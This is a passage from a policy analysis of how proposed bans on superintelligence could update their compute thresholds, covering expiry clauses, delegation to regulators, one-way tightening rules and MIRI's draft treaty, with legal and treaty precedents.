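At first the government decided not to change the law. Kay Patterson, a senator from the governing party and a former health minister, then drafted a bill based on the committee's advice. The prime minister, John Howard, allowed members a conscience vote. The Senate passed the bill in November 2006 by 34 votes to 32, and the House of Representatives passed it in December by 82 to 62. It took effect in June 2007, almost 18 months after the committee reported.

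Whether this corrected a mistake is debatable. The best-known sign of scientific progress since 2002 was a South Korean team's claim to have made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and investigators found that claim fraudulent just as the committee was finishing its work. Opponents could fairly argue that the science had changed less than the politics. But the review gave the legislature detailed advice that the government had not written, and a senator could turn that advice into law even though ministers had first rejected it. Article 112 has not yet done this.

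### California's yearly recommendations

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency and safety for advanced AI, is closer to the European model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Every year, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether this and related definitions still fit the technology, and give the legislature any recommended changes. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

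The department must consider sensible questions, such as whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it, but legislators don't have to vote on its advice. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024, and its successor keeps the yearly assessment but leaves the decision to the legislature.

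That may be a reasonable compromise for a law that mainly requires companies to publish information and report incidents, since a company wrongly covered only has to do some extra paperwork. Under a ban, the same delay could keep a harmless project illegal for another year or leave a dangerous one legal.

### What made a review effective

| Review | Fixed deadline | Independent reviewer | Draft text to vote on | Duty to decide |
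|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU list of banned practices | Yes, missed the first time | No | Not from the review | No |
| Biological weapons conferences | About every five years | No | Draft declarations | No, and any member can block |
| Australian cloning ban | Yes, met | Yes | From a senator | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, first due January 2027 | No, a state department | Not required | No |
| American air pollution limits | Yes, enforceable in court | Independent advisers | The agency's proposed rule | Yes |

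A deadline mainly helps when somebody can enforce it or the reviewer takes it seriously. The committee's independence mattered in Australia because the government didn't want the change and could not control what the committee recommended. In the EU, the Commission was judging whether a law it had proposed needed amending, and the responsible commissioner thought at the time that existing laws were enough.

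Legislators need draft text to act on a finding that a "potential regulatory gap" exists. Patterson's bill gave them text they could pass, and Spain and France supplied wording that European governments could negotiate over. A statute could require reviewers to attach a draft amendment to any report that finds a gap, which would save months between agreeing that there is a problem and drafting a solution.

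Neither the Australian nor the European legislature had a duty to vote on its review. Australia's change depended on a determined senator and a prime minister who allowed a free vote, and Europe's depended on four governments that could threaten to block a bill. Members of the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, must decide on any change to the Schedules that a government proposes, but for two decades nobody proposed adding the Novichoks. A scheduled review with an independent reviewer could have led to that proposal.

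Even with a duty to vote, members could vote to keep a bad boundary, and under a consensus rule a single government could still block the correction. The process would also have to be much quicker than Australia's, which took 18 months to get from the report to the new law, because algorithmic progress would keep weakening a compute limit during such a delay.

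## What happens to a ban that has an expiry date?

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the legislature can't keep the rule in force past that date by ignoring a critical review. Congress passes temporary and permanent laws by the same steps, and it can repeal either kind or extend a temporary one. The only difference is that a temporary law expires if Congress does nothing.

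That difference matters because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. When the First Congress debated an end date for a law on import duties, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single house could block a repeal, according to Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*. With an end date, the president or a single house can instead make the law lapse by blocking its renewal. In today's Senate, 41 of 100 members can usually stop a bill by refusing to end debate on it, so they could prevent the repeal of a permanent ban on superintelligence or the renewal of a temporary one.

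### Why legislators use expiry dates

An expiry date makes a strict law easier to pass. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (2022) notes that it reassures critics, and that legislatures often add one to controversial laws they pass quickly in a crisis. Gersen argues that opponents of a three-year law have little reason to try to repeal it, because blocking its renewal takes less effort. They are likely to treat a ten-year law as permanent at first, so a long term probably wins over fewer of them.

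Legislators also have to look at the subject again once they know more. Gersen considers this most useful for newly recognised risks, where the first law is likely to contain mistakes and public fear may be exaggerated. A ban that Congress passed in the weeks after an AI accident would fit this description well. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest, since legislators can punish a company at the next renewal if it misled them at the last one.

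Renewal also gives reformers a bill to amend. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, argues that amending a bill already going through the legislature is far easier than starting a new one. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes became law through such an amendment, and a sunset clause would bring a bill to the legislature on a schedule.

Evidence is mixed on whether legislators use an expiry date to reconsider a law. Kysar (2011) disputes that sunset clauses tend to give them better information or more flexibility. Gersen found cases where legislators seemed to use the opportunity and cases where they didn't. Congress extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers, and later made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it hardly affected hiring. But it let a tax break for employers' legal-services plans expire in 1992. From 1976, about half the American states passed laws that put an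 end date on agencies or regulations, but legislatures kept renewing most of them, according to Ranchordás's *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy*. According to Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, the state laws worked best where expiry was a credible threat and renewal was an active choice instead of a habit.

Governments put end dates on treaties too. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2020) studied a random sample of agreements and found that the typical one has an end date. Just over half of the environmental agreements had one, as did more than 80% of the economic ones. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) explains that governments are more willing to accept a demanding treaty when they can renegotiate it after an unpredictable change.

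This works less well if members learn little between renewals. *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, an earlier paper on the same theory, finds that random variation in outcomes weakens the case for renegotiating. A successful ban on superintelligence would have a similar problem, because several quiet years would look the same whether the ban had prevented a disaster or there had never been any danger.

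### Three bans that came up for renewal

In 1994 the US Congress banned the manufacture and sale of semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. The law named some guns and covered any semi-automatic rifle that took a detachable magazine and had at least two of five features, including a folding stock, a pistol grip and a bayonet mount. Manufacturers got around the ban years before it was due to end by removing features until only one was left, and the rifles they sold fired just as fast.

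The approaching expiry date led some members of Congress to propose a better boundary. A 2003 House bill would have made the ban permanent and extended it to rifles with just one listed feature. But the proposal that got furthest only added ten years to the existing ban. The Senate approved it in March 2004, by 52 votes to 47, as an amendment to another bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but the Senate then rejected the full bill, House leaders never held a vote, and the ban lapsed on 13 September 2004. The House passed a new ban with a one-feature test in July 2022, but the Senate didn't.

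A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department found that the ban's effect on gun violence was likely to be small at best, partly because guns and magazines made before 1994 had stayed legal. Opponents could say this shows that the sunset clause worked as intended, but Congress never made a decision on that evidence. The ban ended even though a majority of senators wanted to keep it.

The American ban on fentanyl-related substances survived repeated expiry dates. The original 2018 order could last only two years. Congress extended the ban in February 2020 and then several more times, mostly in bills to fund the government. One extension lasted only three weeks, but Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025.

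The renewals produced useful evidence, because the 2020 extension ordered the Government Accountability Office to study the ban. They also led to a 2021 proposal from the Biden administration for a quicker way to remove any member of the family that turned out to be harmless. After five years of deciding whether to keep the ban, Congress passed a permanent law that made research on these substances easier but left out that proposal and kept the 2018 chemical definition. Part of the reason may be that a funding bill that has to pass within days leaves little time to debate chemistry.

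The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that had tested one before 1967. Italy and West Germany didn't want to give up the option forever, so negotiators agreed that after 25 years, members would decide by majority whether to continue the treaty indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. Koremenos cites these negotiations as evidence that uncertainty leads governments to limit a treaty's duration. Members couldn't choose to end the treaty at once, so a disagreement about its length was less dangerous than it would have been under an ordinary sunset clause.

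In May 1995 members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without a vote. The countries without nuclear weapons used the occasion to win promises, including a stronger review process and a 1996 target for finishing a treaty banning nuclear tests. The treaty kept its distinction between the five nuclear powers and everyone else. Governments did widen the inspectors' powers in 1997, but mainly because Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. Once the treaty was permanent, the countries without nuclear weapons had less leverage, and the review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document.

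Expiry therefore ended one of these bans and led governments to make the other two permanent, but it never changed what a ban covered. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement is a better precedent. It set export quotas for each country, and according to Koremenos, members redrew them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first agreement and the last. African producers wanted room to increase their exports, and members could not reach a new agreement until they had settled the quotas, whereas Congress could renew the fentanyl ban by changing only a date.

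### How long should a ban last before renewal?

Ranchordás argues that the duration of a temporary law should fit the speed of the industry it governs. American tax credits for wind power came up for renewal every three years, but a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, so investors couldn't count on the credits and held back.

No single duration suits a ban on superintelligence. Algorithmic progress can make a compute limit outdated within a year, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades. If legislators renewed the whole ban every year to keep its compute limit current, they would risk losing the ban each time. If each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the ban would have a 59% chance of surviving five renewals and a 35% chance of surviving ten. Even with a 99% chance at each renewal, it would have about a 10% chance of lapsing within ten years.

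Companies can also prepare for a date they know in advance. A developer could legally buy chips and build a data centre during the ban, then begin a training run that the ban had prohibited the day after it ended. Under US law, people can still be punished for breaking a temporary law while it was in force, unless the law provides otherwise, but a developer who waited wouldn't have broken it. If Congress restored the ban six months later, it could stop further training but couldn't recall a model that somebody had already copied.

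### Bans that end on a condition

Supporters of an AI ban usually want it to last until a condition is met, however long that takes. Ranchordás describes something similar, the "sunrise clause", which keeps a rule from taking effect until somebody verifies that a condition has been met. For example, a law could allow driverless taxis once they had passed certain safety tests. A condition avoids an arbitrary date, but somebody has to decide when it has been met.

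Gangur's *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* sorts laws that expire when a condition is met by how certain the expiry is. In the most certain cases, a public authority establishes that the condition is met and announces it in an official source of law, such as a statute book. In the least certain, expiry may depend on somebody outside government and on information that isn't public. Gangur questions whether expiry of this last kind is legal, since people may be unable to find out whether the law still applies to them.

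The Statement on Superintelligence doesn't say who would decide whether its two conditions for ending the ban, scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, had been met. A government that copied this wording into law would have to choose which scientists count and how many may disagree. Public support would be easier to measure, through a referendum or a vote in parliament, but it could disappear after the ban had ended.

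Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions, though they leave the exact terms open:

- a strong field of research on AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), with a record of solving problems over several years
- an established consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
- a globally monitored project that would develop AI with due caution

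World leaders could also require solutions to other problems, such as unemployment or the concentration of power.

An inspector could confirm that a monitored project existed. The condition about alignment methods is much harder to certify. Scher and colleagues themselves point out that researchers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over, but would get only one chance to find out whether the methods also work on a system that could. A good record on weaker systems is evidence, but the certifier would still have to judge how far it carries over to the stronger one.

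According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, any fundamental change needs consensus on an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China. If lifting the restrictions counts as such a change, either country could keep them in place even if every scientist thought it was safe to lift them. Supporters of the ban may welcome that, since ending it early could be catastrophic, but a country that felt cheated might leave the agreement.

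The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on superintelligence has no end date, but its pause on advanced AI would end once the new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders and Casar. That condition is easier to check than a scientific consensus, because anybody can see whether an agency has published rules. But it could be met before AI has become safe. A president could end the pause early with weak rules or extend it for years by leaving the rules unfinished. A law could reduce both risks by specifying what the rules must contain and letting a court or an independent board decide whether they were complete.

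The whaling ban shows what can happen when scientists assess one condition for lifting a ban but governments make the decision. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 seasons. It promised to reassess whale stocks by 1990 and consider new limits. Its scientists then developed a cautious way to calculate safe catches, which the commission accepted in 1994. But members never agreed on how to inspect the hunt, many opposed whaling on principle, and the limits stayed at zero. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling. Opponents of whaling can count the ban as a success because most countries still observe it, but whaling countries have reason to be wary of accepting a temporary ban if opponents of the banned activity can add conditions later.

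### Letting only the boundary expire

A law can also make its core prohibition permanent and put an end date only on the limits that define what it covers. Developing superintelligence would always be illegal, but a compute limit might expire after 12 months, and a named body would then have to set it again, even if it chose the same number.

Some treaties already let their parts end at different times. Kouroutakis (2022), in *Sunset Clauses in International Law and their Consequences for EU Law*, distinguishes clauses that end a whole treaty from those that apply to only some of it. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, a country that withdraws must protect existing energy investments for another 20 years. An AI treaty could similarly continue inspections for some years after its limits expire.

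Most of Australia's federal regulations lapse about ten years after registration unless the government remakes them, while the Acts of Parliament that authorise them continue. That would be far too long for a compute limit. If the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third each year, the limit would be too high by a factor of about 59,000 after ten years. But the arrangement lets an outdated regulation expire without ending the Act.

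The law also has to state what happens to its limit on training, say 10²⁴ FLOP, if the deadline passes and nobody has set a new one.

| What the law provides | Dangerous project | Harmless project | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole ban ends | Legal | Legal | Developers of dangerous systems |
| Only the limit ends | Illegal, but prosecutors must prove what it was likely to produce | Legal | Developers who expect to avoid conviction |
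| The limit falls to 10²³ FLOP | Illegal above the new limit, and under the core prohibition | Illegal above the new limit | People who want less AI of any kind |

If the limit expires but the core prohibition remains, the law is looser than before the deadline, and the prohibition is hard to enforce by itself. Any company that found the limit inconvenient would have a reason to delay the discussion, for example by disputing the evidence or asking for another consultation.

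A stricter default reverses those incentives. If the limit automatically falls tenfold when officials miss a deadline, companies need a new decision and have a reason to give officials the data for it. The cut would also offset some of the algorithmic progress made while officials were late. At g = 10, a tenfold cut each year would roughly keep pace with that progress. At g = 3, it would be more than three times larger than needed. Even a model the size of GPT-3, from 2020, would be illegal after the first missed deadline. After the second, the limit would be 10²² FLOP, the level below which Scher and colleagues would leave training unmonitored.

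A political deadlock would therefore restrict harmless projects, and opponents of AI in general could cause one on purpose. Companies that had already trained large models might also welcome a deadlock, because the lower limit would stop new competitors but would not apply to existing models. A smaller automatic cut would reduce these problems but would protect less well against fast progress. The law would also have to specify how to treat a training run that is under way when the limit falls. If the old limit applied to any run that began before the deadline, developers would rush to start runs in time.

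The EU has tried a stricter default in its rules on hazardous substances in electronics. The ban on lead is permanent, but exemptions for uses without a good substitute expire, usually within five years. A company that wants to keep an exemption must apply with evidence at least 18 months before it ends, so the burden falls on whoever benefits from it. However, the exemption expires automatically only if nobody applies to renew it. Otherwise, it stays in force until the European Commission decides on the application. Some exemptions for lead that were due to end in July 2021 lasted about four more years because the Commission was slow to decide.

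## Who may move the line, and in which direction?

If a limit expires every year, somebody has to set the next one. Algorithmic progress is a reason to give that job to a small body that can act within weeks. But the maximum sentence is 20 years under the American superintelligence bill and life under the British one, and people normally expect an elected legislature to decide what they can be imprisoned for and to put it in writing beforehand. If a regulator can halve a compute limit overnight, continuing a project that was legal the day before may be a crime.

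### What an American agency may turn into a crime

This conflict arose in American drug law in the 1980s. Adding a drug to the national lists typically took 6 to 12 months, and sellers used the time to market slightly altered versions. In 1984 Congress let the attorney general list a drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The attorney general passed the power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which used it in 1987 against a stimulant called Euphoria. While the temporary order was in force, agents found a laboratory for making the drug in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. The Toubys received sentences of 42 and 27 months, according to the appeal court's ruling in *United States v. Touby*.

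The Toubys relied on the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving its lawmaking power to anyone else. Congress can still leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the temporary listing. The attorney general had to consider how people were abusing the drug, how widely, and with what risk to public health, and find that it had no accepted medical use. The order expired after a year, or 18 months if permanent listing was under way. Nobody could challenge a temporary order directly in court, but a defendant could contest it at trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall, who agreed with the result, thought the Constitution required that opportunity when criminal law enforces an agency's rules.

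An AI law could copy this arrangement. A regulator would make the findings specified in the statute, lower the compute limit after 30 days' notice, and then go through the full procedure to make the change permanent. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, it falls by about a sixth in 30 days, but by two-thirds in six months.

The Supreme Court left open whether Congress must give an agency more precise guidance when breaking the agency's rules is a crime. A case about a taillight could settle this. Prosecutors charged Gregory Pheasant under a regulation of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the country's public land. The Cato Institute's *Pheasant v. United States* reports that a district judge dismissed the charge because the bureau, not Congress, had created the crime, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision. A dissent in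 the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Pheasant* argued that criminal law needs a more demanding test. The justices were due to consider Pheasant's petition on 28 September 2026, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Pheasant v. United States* (2026). In October, Berry's *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* (2026) urged the Court to stop agencies from creating crimes.

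The lenient test survives for now. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a charge on telephone companies that the communications regulator recalculates every quarter. Congress had described the services the charge pays for as an "evolving level", and the Court accepted this because the statute still limited what the regulator could fund. A year later the justices declined to hear a challenge to the law that phases down HFCs, the refrigerants in the ozone treaty's Kigali Amendment. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* says the HFC case had given them a chance to change or replace the test.

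However, that case concerned a telephone charge, not a crime punishable by prison. The law blog Notice & Comment notes that Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, and the three dissenters all wanted Congress to give more guidance when it delegates more power. Congress could ban superintelligence and tell an agency to set the compute limit at a tenth of what the agency estimates superintelligence would need. That statute should be fairly safe from legal challenge, because Congress would have made the policy decision and left the agency a technical one. A statute that let an agency outlaw any capability it considered dangerous would be much easier to challenge.

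Criminal laws must also be clear enough for people to follow, even when Congress writes every word. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law about crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how much risk was too much. Defendants could make a similar argument against the Sanders–Casar ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Prosecutors could reply that the Court did not object to having juries judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A published compute limit largely avoids this dispute, so letting an agency set a number can make a criminal law clearer.

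The agency needs explicit permission to move the line. In the Las Vegas massacre of 2017, a gunman used bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. The federal firearms bureau then decided that bump stocks legally were machine guns. Owners who did not destroy them or hand them in within 90 days risked up to ten years in prison. In 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the ban because bump stocks did not fit the definition of a machine gun that Congress had written.

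That year the Court also ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, considers what this could mean for an early version of California's SB 1047, which covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. If Congress adopted this wording without naming an agency to calculate the equivalent figure for later years, companies could challenge any figure an agency published.

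An agency with explicit power to adjust a training-compute threshold might still be unable to replace it with a capability test. Under the major questions doctrine, courts look for clear authorisation from Congress before they accept an agency decision of great economic or political importance. Lawyers disagree about how strong the doctrine is after the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs. The *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) calls it "reinvigorated", while an essay listed in The Regulatory Review's *The Supreme Court’s 2025-2026 Regulatory Term* (2026) finds it "more tenuous". Drafters can avoid the risk by giving the agency explicit power to change the metric as well as the threshold.

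Ordinary procedure also causes delay. American agencies must normally publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and answer them, which can take several months to several years. White House review of important rules typically adds several months. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) recommends that Congress exempt AI licensing from both. That would save time, but outsiders would lose their best chance to point out that a new limit covers something harmless.

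### A legislature that keeps the last word

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938, gives Congress nearly complete control over changes to its definition of an advanced AI system, which is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, the energy secretary may propose a new definition by rule, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, so it is as hard to pass as a new law. The bill sets no deadline for a vote and doesn't protect the resolution from a filibuster.

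The procedure does give lawmakers a draft to vote on, unlike the EU's first review of its banned practices. The secretary may also propose a different kind of definition, such as a capability test. Every year the secretary must send Congress an updated plan that accounts for improvements in algorithmic efficiency. But if Congress doesn't act on the plan or the proposed rule, the 10²⁶ figure stays in force, even if it is out of date.

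Such tight control is surprising because the bill carries no prison penalty. Developers who stay out of its testing programme face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

Congress could let a new limit take effect unless legislators stop it. American law already works this way for most regulations, but stopping one takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress can't let one house block a rule by itself, because the Supreme Court ruled this arrangement unconstitutional in 1983.

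### Europe and Britain

Under the EU's treaties, legislators can't let the Commission change the essential elements of a law by delegated act. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules for sea patrols because they gave border guards powers over people, such as searching their ships, and only legislators could make such political choices. The Commission therefore couldn't decide by delegated act to ban superintelligence.

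The European Commission could probably adjust a compute limit within a ban by delegated act, because the EU already uses delegated acts to widen what a crime covers. Since 2018, the Commission has been able to add new drugs to the list in the EU's law on drug trafficking. National governments then have six months to apply their criminal law to those drugs. In 2022 the Commission added two stimulants, 3-MMC and 3-CMC, this way.

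British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament for giving ministers too much power, so the main check is political. Under the negative procedure, a minister's regulations stand unless either house votes them down, normally within 40 days. The House of Commons last did this in 1979. Under the affirmative procedure, both houses have to vote in favour. Members can almost never amend regulations under either procedure, so they must accept a flawed list or reject it entirely.

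Some British Acts give ministers powers to amend Acts of Parliament by regulation. Critics call these "Henry VIII powers", after a 1539 law that let the king legislate by proclamation. House of Lords committees have repeatedly complained that governments overuse them, and have objected in particular to ministers creating criminal offences by regulation. ControlAI's bill, which lets ministers decide much of what goes on its lists, would face the same criticism.

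Elected members can vote on a ban without delaying it if the vote can come after the ban takes effect, as it can for drugs in Britain. Since 2011 the home secretary has been able to ban a new drug at once, for up to a year, but the order lapses unless both houses of Parliament approve it within 40 days. Supplying a drug banned this way carries up to 14 years in prison. The first order, in 2012, covered methoxetamine, which resembles ketamine, and Parliament approved a permanent ban the next year.

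### Consent between states

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that accept it. Members of the chemical weapons and ozone treaties agreed in advance that later votes could bind them. The whaling treaty lets a member opt out of a new catch limit by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected to the zero limits of 1982 and still hunts whales legally. An opt-out would do more damage to an AI ban, because companies could move training to a country that opted out, and a dangerous system trained there could harm people everywhere. A veto like the one in MIRI's draft treaty prevents this, but it lets one government keep an outdated limit in place.

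Majority votes can also conflict with national constitutions. In 2006 a US appeals court held that American courts could not enforce as law a decision by the ozone treaty's members on how much methyl bromide farmers could still use. This was partly because letting an international body make US law would raise a problem under the constitutional limits on delegating lawmaking power. Congress can avoid this problem by passing a law that requires an American agency to follow the treaty.

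### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

In its 1990 ozone law, Congress had done this for some treaty changes, but only in one direction. If the treaty's members speed up a chemical's phaseout, the Environmental Protection Agency must do the same, and it can also speed one up in response to new scientific evidence. It can't extend the statute's deadlines. The agency used a regulation to move the end of CFC production from 2000 up to 1996. But when farmers wanted more time to replace methyl bromide, whose production was due to end in 2001, Congress had to amend the law in 1998 to allow production until 2005.

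A ban on dangerous AI could work the same way, with a regulator able to lower the compute limit at once but only the legislature able to raise it. The main argument for this is that a company can restart a project that was wrongly stopped, but nobody can recall a dangerous system that other people have copied. Suppose allowing a dangerous project does 100 times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. Officials should then stop any project with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous (1 ÷ 101). Tightening is also more urgent, because algorithmic progress keeps weakening the limit while officials deliberate.

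Several existing rules treat tightening a ban differently from loosening it. One is in CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, which bans commercial trade in the most threatened species.

| Rule | To tighten | To loosen |
|---|---|---|
| US temporary drug bans | DEA order after 30 days' notice | Lapse unless the DEA completes the full procedure |
| UK temporary drug bans | Minister's order, at once | Lapse within a year, or after 40 days without Parliament's approval |
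| US ozone deadlines | Agency regulation | Act of Congress |
| US appliance efficiency standards | Agency regulation | Act of Congress |
| CITES trade ban | One two-thirds vote | One vote to move a species to a weaker list, then years of monitoring before a vote to remove it |

The appliance standards show that a one-way rule can survive a change of government. In January 2001 the outgoing Clinton administration required new air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration tried to reduce this to 20%, but an appeals court stopped it in 2004 because the law forbids the energy department from weakening a standard. Legislators can still loosen a standard if enough of them agree, as in 2025, when Congress and the president cancelled a Biden-era standard for gas water heaters.

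### When tightening goes too far

If officials can easily lower a limit but rarely raise it, a limit set too low will usually stay too low. Suppose their estimates of a safe limit in three successive years are 10²⁴, 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The limit stays at 10²³, although the latest evidence supports a figure five times higher. The 1% rule has a similar drawback, since 99 of every 100 projects with exactly a 1% chance of being dangerous would be harmless.

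The drug laws reduce this problem by making quick bans temporary. In 1985 the DEA temporarily banned benzylfentanyl, a relative of fentanyl that turned out to have almost no opioid effect. The ban lapsed without anyone having to prove that the chemical was harmless, though the agency didn't formally remove it from its published list until 2010. An AI law could similarly make emergency cuts to the limit expire after 18 months. But a necessary cut might also lapse if the regulator is slow to finish the procedure for making it permanent.

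Opposition can also stop officials from using their power to tighten a ban when the target is popular. In August 2016 the DEA announced a temporary ban on kratom, a plant that many Americans take for pain or to stop using opioids. Users protested, members of Congress objected, and the agency withdrew the plan six weeks later. Treaty members may resist as well. In 2019, southern African countries that wanted to sell ivory said they would have to reconsider their membership of CITES, though they stayed. An AI regulator that abruptly banned tools used by thousands of companies could expect similar opposition.

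*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests limiting how far a regulator can extend a law. Legislators could add a purpose clause that restricts updates to the most advanced models or to those that substantially increase a named risk. They could also require stronger evidence before including open-source systems. Both proposals would make a ban harder to tighten, so it would be less likely to overreach but would protect people somewhat less.

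Tightening the limit can also protect companies that are already ahead. In the 1970s Congress set strict pollution limits for new power plants but exempted most old ones, and utilities kept many old plants running for decades. If an AI regulator cut the limit on training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP but exempted existing models, a company that had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP the year before could keep selling it, while new competitors could not use as much compute to train theirs. Extending the new limit to existing models would remove this advantage, but customers might lose a product they relied on.

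The two versions of SB 1047 show how legislators can write a definition that widens or narrows over time without giving anybody the power to change it. The early version compared models to a 2024 model, so it would have covered smaller training runs as methods improved. The final version exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, it would have exempted more models, including dangerous ones, and only a new statute could have changed the dollar figure.

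### Who might loosen the limit

A one-way rule is most useful if officials are likely to loosen a limit for bad reasons. Many of the people who know enough to set a limit have worked for AI companies or may want to, and regulators depend on the companies for data. Governments also want their own industries to succeed, as France and Germany showed when they pressed for a higher EU threshold. Without a vote in Congress, the US Commerce Department opened the way in January 2026 for sales of much more powerful chips to China.

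Having independent experts set the limit now offers less protection in the United States. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and members of most similar bodies have probably lost their protection from dismissal too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A president who wanted a looser AI limit could replace experts who refused to loosen it.

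Congress could respond with voting rules, such as a minimum number of members present or a supermajority that includes the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can slow an agency or stop it from acting. For an AI ban, Congress could require the supermajority only for loosening the limit, so that a simple majority could still tighten it quickly. If the president dismissed the minority members, the remaining members could not loosen the limit.

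Industry can also gain influence by supplying the figures that regulators use. A private company first projects the costs and revenues used to set the quarterly US telephone charge. The regulator reviews these projections, revises them if necessary and publishes the charge. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement because the regulator has the final say, but in 1936 it had struck down a law that let coal producers set rules for their competitors. A private laboratory could therefore recommend a compute limit to an American regulator, but AI companies could not set the limit for the whole industry. The regulator would still need enough expertise to notice a bad figure.

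Bad motives can also lead officials to tighten a limit. Farber (2026), in *Gorsuch is (Partly) Right*, warns that broad powers over emergencies and national security invite abuse. A president who controls the regulator could use an emergency cut to the limit to punish a company for criticising the government. A law can make this harder by requiring the same limit for every developer, because officials then can't stop one company's training run without stopping every other run of that size.

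## How would the proposed superintelligence bans update themselves?

MIRI's draft agreement would let one official change a worldwide limit on AI training overnight. The British bill would let the home secretary order a single developer to stop work for up to six months. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal agency, but the sponsors' summary doesn't explain how that agency would change the rules.

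### MIRI's draft agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limits post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement took effect, to 10²³ FLOP. In the monitored band between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, an American and a Chinese inspector at the site must both approve each run in writing and check that it uses only techniques on an approved list. A note in the same document contradicts this requirement by describing these runs as needing "reporting but not approval". Countries must also move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities.

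A new technical body would test recently trained models to check whether these limits still made sense. Its Director-General would send proposed changes to the Executive Council, where either the United States or China could veto them. The draft sets no deadline for a decision. All members would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the Council could amend it.

If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the training limits, the permitted size of a chip cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research the same day, without the Council's prior approval. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. If either the United States or China refuses, the previous limit returns.

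Requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them, as Scher and colleagues point out. But it also means that two governments must agree before a limit can be lowered, so a deadlock gradually loosens the ban.

For large training runs, a veto would do less damage than this suggests. Suppose the Director-General cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, China agrees and the United States refuses. After 30 days, runs between the two figures are no longer banned outright, but they still need both inspectors' approval, and the Chinese inspector can refuse every one. A veto matters much more for small runs and clusters, because nobody inspects runs below 10²² FLOP or clusters of up to 16 H100s. If one country refuses to confirm a cut to either figure, the runs or clusters between the old and new figures go back to being unmonitored.

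The draft doesn't specify whether either country may veto an emergency change before its 30 days are over. Each has a general power to veto the technical body's decisions, so either could claim the right to veto an emergency change on the first day. The draft also doesn't forbid a Director-General from reissuing the same emergency change on day 31.

Another version of the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives no country a veto over these changes. Its Council has 15 seats, including one for each permanent member of the UN Security Council. If members don't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to confirm a new limit, and no single government could bring back an outdated one. But other members could outvote the United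 States and China on rules that affect American and Chinese companies most. Either country might respond by leaving, which takes 12 months' notice under both versions.

### The British bill

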